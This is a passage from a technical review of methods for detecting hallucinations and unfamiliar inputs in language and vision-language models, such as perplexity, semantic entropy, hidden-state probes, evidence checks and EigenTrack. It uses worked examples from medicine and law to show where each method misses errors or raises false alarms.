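Other combinations have worked well on particular kinds of shift. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) searches for nearest neighbours separately in the main and leftover parts of the features. It reached an AUROC of 0.949 on images with simulated sensor noise, and detecting such noise could help a hospital notice a faulty machine. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines signals from several layers of a network. On a medical benchmark, the unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted were mostly difficult cases, with problems such as blur and subtle changes in appearance.

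These methods address only part of the objection. They can recover information that a single score leaves out, but not information that the network never encoded. If a network represents dogs and cats identically, no combination of its numbers will separate them. Running the newer methods on the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks would be a good test. The methods still learn only from familiar examples, so the learnability theorems discussed earlier apply to them.

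Li and colleagues overstate the problem when they call all detection of unfamiliar inputs fundamentally flawed. A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 on very different inputs could be a useful safeguard against a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, even if it measures the wrong thing in principle. It is a much weaker safeguard against the shifts professionals are likely to meet, such as a teenager's chest film or a contract from a neighbouring state.

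### What a perfect detector would still miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be the wrong tool for catching errors. Users need a detector of "out-of-model-scope" inputs, meaning those the model gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar.

In their example, a network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary pictures and 80.4% of the same pictures after brightening. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the ordinary pictures and 196 on the bright ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, with the ordinary pictures as its reference distribution, would flag every bright picture. It would catch 196 errors, miss 63, and flag 804 correct answers. If only 100 of the 2,000 pictures were bright, the detector would catch about 20 of 139 errors, or 14%.

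Guérin and colleagues note that a classifier always makes an error on an unfamiliar input when none of its labels is correct, such as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown a fox. This does not apply to language models, which can write that a picture shows something unusual or work out an answer to a new kind of question.

They also tested six detectors on 54 combinations of data and network. They concluded that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the best detector of errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based landing, also treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

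Hallucinations make the mismatch worse because so many occur on ordinary inputs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize randomly chosen visits to an emergency department, and 42 of the summaries contained hallucinations. If the department's usual notes were the reference distribution, a perfect input detector would flag none of these visits, and all 42 summaries would pass.

Detectors could raise just as many false alarms. If clean exam text were the reference, a perfect detector would flag every misspelled exam question described earlier, even though GPT-4o mini still answered most of them correctly.

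Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch. This makes sense where answers have been graded, but a hospital has no graded answers for a kind of case it has never tested. An alarm on such a case means that nobody at the hospital has measured how often the model is right on similar cases, not that the answer is probably wrong. This is useful to know even if the answer is correct. If the share of X-rays that trigger an alarm rises from 1% to 8% in a month, staff can grade a sample of the flagged X-rays to find out whether the model still reads them well.

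## Detectors of false answers and what they miss

Because many hallucinations occur on ordinary inputs, a hospital or law firm also needs a detector that examines the answer. Most of these detectors use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement between repeated answers, the model's hidden states, or outside evidence. Each kind catches some false statements, but probabilities and agreement often fail when a model is confidently wrong, and outside evidence can be missing or out of date.

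### Token probability

Perplexity is the usual way to turn token probabilities into a measure of confidence, and it requires almost no extra computation. It is low when the model assigned high probability to the tokens it generated.

A model can be sure of a fact but unsure how to word it. If it is equally likely to write "twice daily", "two times a day" or "every 12 hours", each phrase has a probability of about one third, so a correct answer looks doubtful to a detector that relies on probability.

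Averaging over tokens can also hide a false detail. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance question whose answer was December 15, 2022. The model gave the right day and month but the wrong year, 2021. Suppose a 30-token answer contains such a mistake, and the model gave the wrong digit a probability of 0.4 and every other token 0.98. The answer's perplexity is 1.05. A true answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9, because the model could have phrased things a little differently, has a perplexity of 1.11, so perplexity ranks it as more suspicious than the false one.

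Perplexity is a reasonable baseline. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same model answers for each detector. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 for question answering, 0.83 for using software tools and 0.64 for summaries. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked worse in all three tasks.

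Some detectors score each token separately before combining the scores. In *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) trained a classifier that converts the logits for each token in a vision-language model's answer into a probability *p* that the answer is truthful. They add up log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over the first ten tokens and flag the answer if the total is negative. If the first three tokens give probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the running total is −0.98, although the answer would have passed on the first token alone.

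On average, this method's AUROC was 9.4 points higher than that of a classifier using only the first token, and 12.1 points higher than that of P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True". But the method needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, about 32,000 numbers per token, and its tests used older open models.

### Agreement between repeated answers

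Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing what several answers mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. A second model then groups the answers. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, as "four years" and "48 months" do. The score is

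semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, P(c) is simply the share of the answers in that group.

Suppose a law firm asks a model how long a buyer has to sue over a sale of goods, and the right answer is four years. The table gives the score for each of four possible sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
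|---|---|---|
| All mean "four years", in various wordings | 10 | 0 |
| Six say four years, three say six, one says two | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Each gives a different period | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |
| All mean "six years" | 10 | 0 |

Every answer in the last set is wrong, but the set gets the same score as the first, 0, because its answers all fall into a single group. That group has a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Collecting more answers would not help. A model could easily produce such a set if the legislature shortened the deadline from six years to four after the model's training ended.

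Farquhar and colleagues only claim to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, which suggests that the grouping helps. But in one case it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation.

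Long answers take much more computation to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. A discharge summary with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 new answers, plus the comparisons between them.

Newer results are less encouraging. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested 13 detectors on GPT-5.4's answers to seven sets of questions, several of them financial. Standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the models they tested, for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations, depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group, so the semantic entropy was zero.

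Part of this failure probably comes from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of testing whether each answer implied the other, and changing a digit barely alters an embedding. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, the standard version scored 0.49, while a variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups scored 0.75, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping missed.

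Perplexity, which needs only one answer, also beat semantic entropy in OpenHalDet's question-answering tests with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.76 to 0.63. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, found that semantic entropy beat wording-based entropy. The results may differ because Li, Fang and colleagues' OpenHalDet tests included multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly varies, and used five answers per question instead of ten.

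### Probes on hidden states

A probe is trained to detect signs of error in a model's hidden states. The training requires examples of true and false statements, which are expensive to label in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling. They asked open models more than 20,000 questions, including some about landmark court cases, designed to produce long answers full of names, dates and citations, which they call entities. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated.

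The simplest probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the token belongs to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the mistake may be in only one of them, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation. A stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model, which can change what the model writes unless the training penalizes such changes.

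The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' training data did not include the medical or mathematical prompts.

| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with extra weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

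The advantage is largest on long answers, which most resemble professional work. But when the stronger probe is set to wrongly flag 10% of true entities, it catches only about 70% of false ones. Suppose a legal memo contains 200 names, dates and citations, of which 20 are false. The probe would catch 14 false entities, miss six and flag 18 true ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues say this is not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

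Their method also concentrates on false entities, such as fabricated case names. It can miss false claims about real entities, such as Westlaw's description of *Robers v. U.S.* as holding the opposite of what it held. The labels sometimes cover longer phrases, so a probe may catch some of these errors, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that false relationships between real things are a core limitation. A later paper, *Features as Rewards* (2026), also works at the level of entities, using one probe to find where each entity begins and ends and another to judge whether it is hallucinated.

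Detectors that use hidden states can still perform poorly. In OpenHalDet's question-answering tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the best of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.82 and the worst 0.56. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.66 across all tasks, whether they used hidden states, probabilities or only text.

Huang and colleagues use a vision-language model's hidden states to measure how much its internal features conflict. If one feature gives 0.8 support to a nodule being in the left lung and another gives 0.5 support to the right, the conflict is their product, 0.4. High conflict over many features suggests a hallucination. On three open models, the method's average AUROC was 4 to 10 points higher than those of standard uncertainty measures.

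### Confident errors

A confident error is hardest to catch when the model repeats it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open models and two question sets. Each probe was trained and tested on the same set.

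| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors in a way that almost guarantees semantic entropy will miss them. The drop in probe performance is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If this pattern holds for current models, a growing share of the remaining errors will be self-consistent, and checking whether answers agree won't detect them.

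The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. This helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

Some confident errors disappear when the user words the question differently. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly every time. They put each question in a new setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. They measured the model's confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they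 chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the confidence cut-off, so a detector would have missed them. A related study, *HACK* (2025), found 9% to 43%. Both ranges cover only errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's had at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

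Asking a model the same question in ten different ways might reveal errors that repeating it ten times in the same words would often miss. Kim and colleagues' test for semantic illusions rewords questions in this way, but it does not help if the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a medical question about how to treat a pregnant woman whose symptoms suggest Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline in every order of the answer options that the researchers tried, even though the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The related base model changed its answer when the order changed. A detector based on agreement between answers would flag the base model but miss the instruct model's consistent and more dangerous error.

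Ganesh and colleagues conclude from several benchmarks that detectors measure consistency, not correctness. That conclusion fits semantic entropy well but seems too strong for probes, which still did much better than chance on self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' tests. Ganesh and colleagues also argue that users should be cautious about a correct answer if it changes with the wording of the prompt, because the next user may get a wrong one. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, changing the prompt changed more than half of the answers but barely affected overall accuracy.

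Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, found that a vision-language model's hallucinated answers can stay the same under repeated questioning while its correct answers vary, which is the opposite of what agreement methods assume. Their detector therefore looks for a pattern in the model's responses instead of a single agreement score. It turns a question into a statement, such as "There is a cat in the image", and its negation. The model judges both statements against ten slightly altered copies of the image, then judges reworded versions of both against the original.

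A model that relies on the image should accept either a statement or its negation and reject the other. InstructBLIP tended to be hallucinating when it gave the same answer to rewordings of a statement but contradicted that answer when judging the negation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in a similar way on OODBench.

A classifier trained on 14 measures of this pattern had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84 on one benchmark, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for the best rival on each model. On a harder benchmark, its AUROC for InstructBLIP was 0.60, below the 0.63 of a simple probability measure. The full method runs the vision-language model 30 times per question, although a version with ten runs kept most of the benefit. The method covers only yes-or-no questions, so a hospital would have to turn an X-ray report into separate questions before using it.

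### Checks against evidence

Software can also check the answer against a source instead of relying on the model's confidence. It splits the answer into claims and retrieves passages that may be relevant to each one. Another model then judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it. This method needs only the answer's text from the model, but it can be slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls.

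Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide an error. Suppose a summary says that a patient began taking a blood thinner in March, after a stroke. If the software separately checks that she began the drug in March and that she had a stroke, both claims may pass even though the stroke happened in May. To catch this error, the software has to keep the order of events as part of a claim.

Obeso and colleagues tested their web-search labelling system on reworded Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted 904 factual errors. The system found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, a report with 10 false details and 90 true ones would produce about eight correct alarms and 14 false ones. Evidence for the Wikipedia passages was presumably easy to find online. An obscure court ruling might be harder to check, while details from a patient's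 chart might be easier because the software can compare them with the chart itself.

A source can fail in several ways:

- It may be missing. Treating missing evidence as a sign of hallucination, as Obeso and colleagues did, suits a discharge summary, but in legal research it would flag a real decision that the database hasn't added yet. Accepting everything the search can't settle would let invented cases through, so "not found" needs to be a separate result.
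- It may be outdated. If a database still contains the old six-year deadline, the check will pass "six years" and flag the correct answer, "four years".
- It may be wrong, like a transcript in which the software misheard a drug name.

The same problems affect systems that retrieve documents before they answer. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval can lower the overall hallucination rate but also adds inconsistency, because a change in the prompt can change which documents the system retrieves. A firm could reduce the risk of bad sources by using a fixed, approved collection. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this for medicine, partly because the system can then refuse to answer when the collection has no evidence. But a smaller collection will more often lack the evidence for a true answer.

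The same article calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". This is too optimistic if the gate relies on semantic entropy alone, because a wrong dose repeated ten times would pass. A check against a current dosing guideline could catch the error. For a rare disease with no guideline, comparing repeated answers may be the only automatic check.

### What users of a closed model can run

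Hospitals and law firms often use a closed model through an interface that returns its text and sometimes its token probabilities. These interfaces do not normally return hidden states, so the customer cannot run a white-box detector, though the model's developer could run one and pass on the scores. A customer who buys the model as part of another company's software may not get even the token probabilities.

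The probabilities an interface does return can be incomplete. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely candidates for each token, but GPT-5.4's interface returned only one. Their measure, TopK, normally combines the spread of probability over the candidates with the variation in average probability across ten answers. For GPT-5.4, it could use only the variation across answers. On a model that did return alternatives, increasing the number of candidates from one to three raised TopK's AUROC on finance questions from 0.62 to 0.72.

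For GPT-5.4, the best black-box detector on each of the seven datasets had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.81, and no method was best on all seven. One of the safer choices was a classifier that combines token probabilities with the agreement between answers. Its best version was within 0.05 of the top score in 20 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. But the classifier needs labelled examples from the user's own kind of work. It is also poor at detecting errors that the model repeats with high probability, because both signals are then high, as they often are for correct answers.

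A customer who can't access a closed model's hidden states could pass its answer through an open model and probe that model's hidden states instead. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five open models and tested each on the others' answers. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. This is promising, but the customer would need the hardware to run the open model. The probes also did worse on answers from larger models, and leading commercial models are probably larger than any of the five. Tan and colleagues' second-model probe is less suitable as it stands, because they combined it with a probe on the original model.

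The table below applies these results to the four cases of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and to omissions. A good detector raises no alarm when the output is right. The entries are rough because few of the experiments above compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

| Case | Token probability | Agreement between answers | Probes | Evidence checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input, right output | False alarm if the wording is unusual | Usually passes if the answers agree | Some false alarms on real names and dates | Passes if the search finds a source that supports it |
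| Familiar input, wrong output | Catches some errors when the model was unsure of its words | Catches errors that vary; misses repeated ones | Catches many invented names and dates; weaker on false descriptions of real cases | Catches a false claim if the source is correct |
| Unfamiliar input, right output | False alarm if the subject makes the wording unusual | Usually passes if the answers agree | Depends on the probe's training examples | False alarm if the source is missing or outdated |
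| Unfamiliar input, wrong output | Misses confident errors | Misses an old rule that the model repeats every time | Depends on the probe's training examples | Catches a false claim if the source is current; misses a misfiled case unless someone states the decision as a claim |
| Omission from a true answer | Misses it | Could catch it only if other answers include the missing fact and the software compares their content | Misses it | Misses it, unless the software also checks whether each important fact in the source is in the answer |

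## Detectors tested on both failures and on new data

Ideally, a hospital or law firm would have one detector for both hallucinations and unfamiliar inputs. A few researchers have tried to detect both with one method, or to detect hallucinations with tools designed for unfamiliar inputs. Their results are good but don't show that any method reliably catches both failures. Many detectors also do much worse on data unlike their training examples, sometimes no better than chance, often because they rely on shortcuts such as the type of task an answer comes from.

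### How EigenTrack works

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, tested one method on both failures. It tracks how a model's hidden states vary while the model writes:

1. For each token, the software joins the hidden states from several layers into one long list of numbers. It keeps the lists for the most recent tokens as the rows of a table. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens worked well.
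2. It computes the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much the rows vary in each of several independent directions.
3. It summarizes the eigenvalues in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between them, their entropy and their distance from random noise.
4. A recurrent classifier, a small network that reads these summaries in order and keeps a running memory, decides whether the text is normal.

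The entropy measures how evenly the variation is spread over the directions:

entropy = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is eigenvalue i divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.64, because most of the variation is in one direction. Eigenvalues of 4, 3 and 3 have an entropy of 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10.

The comparison with noise uses the Marchenko–Pastur law, which predicts the eigenvalues of a large table of random numbers. If the table has four times as many columns as rows and its entries are pure noise with a variance of 1, the nonzero eigenvalues should fall between 1 and 9. An eigenvalue of 40 would then mean that the rows share a pattern. Ettori and colleagues expect hidden states to look more like noise when a model hallucinates or receives an unfamiliar input.

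They are inconsistent about whether hallucination raises or lowers the entropy. They write that hallucinated text has flatter eigenvalues and higher entropy, which fits the noise theory, but also that it concentrates variation in a few dominant directions, which would lower the entropy. The contradiction weakens the explanation of why the method works, but it doesn't invalidate the classifier's scores, because the classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with hallucination.

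### What EigenTrack's scores measure

Across seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, EigenTrack's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 for hallucinations and from 0.85 to 0.96 for out-of-distribution inputs. On LLaMA-7B, its AUROC for hallucinations was 0.894, compared with 0.871 for the best competing detector. The table gives the AUROCs for out-of-distribution inputs on three LLaMA models. Cosine distance compares the directions of hidden states, and ODIN is a refinement of the softmax score.

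| Detector | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| ODIN | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| Cosine distance | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| Energy score | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.890 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |

EigenTrack leads by only 0.003 on the 7B model, even though it had the large advantage of a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The other methods used no unfamiliar examples. A hospital could not give a detector labelled examples of a shift that hasn't happened yet.

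The hallucination test has a more serious problem. Ettori and colleagues gave each model a passage with either a question about it or an unrelated question that another model had written. For example, a passage about the Eiffel Tower might come with "When did the tower open?" or "What do penguins eat?" They treated answers to the related questions as factual and answers to the unrelated ones as hallucinated, and had a further model check the answers.

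The input therefore changed along with the answer. The test compares right answers to ordinary inputs with wrong answers to odd ones, and leaves out the other two cases. A detector could score 1.0 just by recognizing that the question doesn't match the passage, without detecting anything about false statements.

EigenTrack's AUROC rose sharply within the first few tokens of an answer. Ettori and colleagues take this as a sign that it detects hallucinations before the errors appear in the text, but a detector of mismatched questions could show the same pattern, because the mismatch is present from the first token.

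The out-of-distribution test compared WebQuestions, a set of general factual questions, with Eurlex, a legal dataset. Ettori and colleagues say that the models had not seen the Eurlex questions in pretraining, and *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), a longer account of the method, makes a similar claim. But the models had probably seen the subject matter, since European Union law is freely available online. The two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and style, so they should be fairly easy to tell apart. A law firm would face a harder task, such as telling a Mississippi contract question from a Texas one.

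EigenTrack scored highest on LLaVA, a vision-language model, but those scores are little evidence of how well it would check X-ray reports. For the hallucination test, Ettori and colleagues added everyday photographs to the same kind of text passages. They did not test whether EigenTrack detects false statements about a picture.

To test whether one detector handles both failures, researchers would need right and wrong answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions. They could then check whether the detector picks out the wrong answers within each group.

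### Out-of-distribution scores for each token

Liu and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research took two scores designed to detect unfamiliar images and applied them to each token that a language model writes. Both use *z*, the hidden state from which the model computes its logits. Each token *c* in the vocabulary has a weight vector w_c and sometimes a constant b_c, and the token's logit is w_c · z + b_c.

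The first score, NCI, measures how closely the hidden state points towards the weight vector of the top-scoring token:

NCI = cos(w_top, z − μ) × |w_top|

The second, fDBD, measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token took over the top place. For a rival token *c*, that distance is

D_c = |(w_top − w_c) · z + (b_top − b_c)| / |w_top − w_c|

and fDBD is the average of D_c over the rivals, divided by |z − μ|. Low values of either score suggest that the model is uncertain. The software averages the score over all the tokens in the answer.

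In the original image detectors, μ is the average hidden state over the training data. Liu and colleagues could not compute this average for a language model, so they replaced it with the point at which the logits are as equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has no constants b_c, this point is zero, so NCI is the top logit divided by the length of the hidden state.

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the weight vectors are (2, 1) for "penicillin", (2, 0) for "aspirin" and (−1, 1) for "latex". The logits are 10, 6 and 1, so NCI is 10/5 = 2. The distance to the boundary with "aspirin" is 4/1 = 4 and to the boundary with "latex" is 9/3 = 3. The average distance is 3.5, so fDBD is 3.5/5 = 0.7. "Latex" has a lower logit than "aspirin" but a closer boundary, so fDBD contains information that the logits alone do not.

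The table gives AUROCs for multiple-choice commonsense questions and school mathematics problems. The fDBD figures use the number of rival tokens that worked best on separate questions from the same dataset.

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B, commonsense | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Qwen-2.5-7B, commonsense | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
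| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.680 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.668 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.772 |

NCI and fDBD are more consistent than the older scores and add less than one millisecond per token, but the gains are modest. On the first test, NCI does no better than the maximum softmax probability, and fDBD still misorders about three in ten pairs. Liu and colleagues also say that the advantage can shrink on short factual answers, which often have only a few tokens.

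Despite their origin, these scores detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues count any incorrect response as a hallucination, and they never tested whether the scores can tell familiar from unfamiliar questions. They also removed the reference distribution when they replaced the training average, so the scores no longer compare an input with anything the model has seen. If a model were confident that the old six-year filing deadline still applied, both scores would probably be high.

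The paper describes the method as robust to distribution shift because it needs no training data. A score that uses no training examples can't overfit to them, but a law firm would still have to choose an alarm threshold, and one chosen on contract questions might not suit tax questions.

### Combining scores with a limit on false alarms

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, borrowed a statistical procedure from out-of-distribution detection. They sample 20 answers to each prompt and compute four scores that measure how much the answers vary, one of which is semantic entropy. They compare each score with the scores of calibration prompts, which are prompts that the model answers well. This comparison gives a p-value:

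p = (1 + number of calibration prompts scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

If there are 999 calibration prompts and 19 of them score at least as high as the new prompt, p is 20/1,000 = 0.020. The software then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It flags the prompt if, for any *j*, the *j*-th smallest is at most

α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] × j/K

where K is the number of scores, α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and ε is a safety margin. With four scores, an α of 10% and a negligible ε, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. A prompt with p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.20 and 0.40 gets flagged, because the second is below 0.024. If only one score were as low as 0.020 and the others were high, the prompt would pass.

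When the calibration set is large enough, the procedure very probably flags at most a share α of the prompts that the model answers well. This guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A hospital that calibrated the procedure on questions about adults would have no guarantee for questions about children. The procedure also isn't guaranteed to catch any particular share of hallucinations.

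The 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong guarantee, so the researchers adjusted the limits to produce a 10% false alarm rate. The combined method then caught 57% to 71% of the bad prompts in CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, and 82% to 91% in TriviaQA. Its main advantage is consistency across datasets. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it caught 68% on CoQA and 91% on TriviaQA, while a score based on shared wording caught 73% and 45%.

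The labelling probably makes these results look better than they are. A prompt counted as good only if at least 18 of its 20 answers resembled the reference answer, so a prompt with 15 right answers and five wrong ones counted as bad. This favours scores that measure variation, since variation among the answers helped determine the label.

### Task type as a shortcut

Li and colleagues point out in the OpenHalDet benchmark paper that most detectors have been tested on only a few datasets, so a high score may reflect something peculiar to those datasets. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear example of this in RAGTruth, a popular collection of model answers based on supplied documents.

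The RAGTruth benchmark has three tasks: answering questions, summarizing articles and turning structured data into prose. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses on the data task, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags all responses on the data task and only those, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal states, scored 0.73 to 0.75, and the well-known probe SAPLMA scored 0.70.

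The rule is useless within a single task, and there the token-level version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on the data task. A probe could identify the data task perfectly from the model's hidden states, so a detector trained on all three tasks could easily learn to rely on the type of task.

A hospital could create the same problem. Suppose it trains a detector on 100 discharge summaries, of which 80 contain errors, and 100 answers about lab results, of which 20 do. A detector that flags every summary and none of the answers has an AUROC of 0.8 on this data. If the hospital then uses it only on summaries, the AUROC is 0.5.

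Dubanowska and colleagues also took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages. AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Training on one RAGTruth task and testing on another also gave results mostly close to chance. This second result is slightly weaker evidence of poor transfer, because some of these detectors scored below 0.61 even on the task they had trained on.

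The way a dataset presents its answers can also provide a shortcut. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of them, including the popular HaluEval, the test prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. On HaluEval, a simple measure of similarity in wording had an AUROC of 0.98. One probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Most detectors scored near 0.5 on the legal dataset. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the same probe scores 0.96 on HaluEval in one of the paper's tables and 0.64 in another.

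### Word position as a shortcut in image descriptions

Vision-language models tend to invent objects late in a description. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested a detector based only on position, which gives each object a higher score the later its name appears, without using the picture or the meaning of the text. Across six open models describing 5,000 photographs, the detector's average AUROC was 0.797, or 0.805 after adjusting for description length. The best of seven detectors using the models' probabilities or internal signals averaged 0.813.

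Chen and colleagues ran three further tests to see which detectors rely on position:

- They deleted the sentences before an object's name, then tried replacing them with neutral text of the same kind instead. If a score falls when the earlier text disappears but not when neutral text replaces it, it depends on position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained 93% and 98% of the fall for two scores based on attention, which measures how much the model draws on each part of its input. It explained only 20% for one of the scores that compare the words with parts of the image.
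- They replaced the photograph with a blank grey image but kept the original description. The two attention scores worked almost as well as before, so they were hardly using the picture.
- They asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which moved hallucinations earlier in the text. The two attention scores then did little better than chance.

A similar change of order could happen in medicine if a model that usually describes the heart and lungs before small nodules were told to list the nodules first. A detector that relied on word position would then rate the nodule findings as more reliable, even though neither the image nor the model's ability to read it had changed.

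The position shortcut is weaker on some newer models. On Gemma 4, position scored 0.72, while the best internal score reached 0.80. Combining scores also helps. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined position with all seven detectors scored 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone.

A detector can also receive word position directly. *HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes each phrase partly by its place in the text, so the third of nine phrases gets a value of 3/9. This may help with ordinary captions, but anyone who wants to use the detector on another kind of report should test it without that feature.

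### Where detectors transfer better

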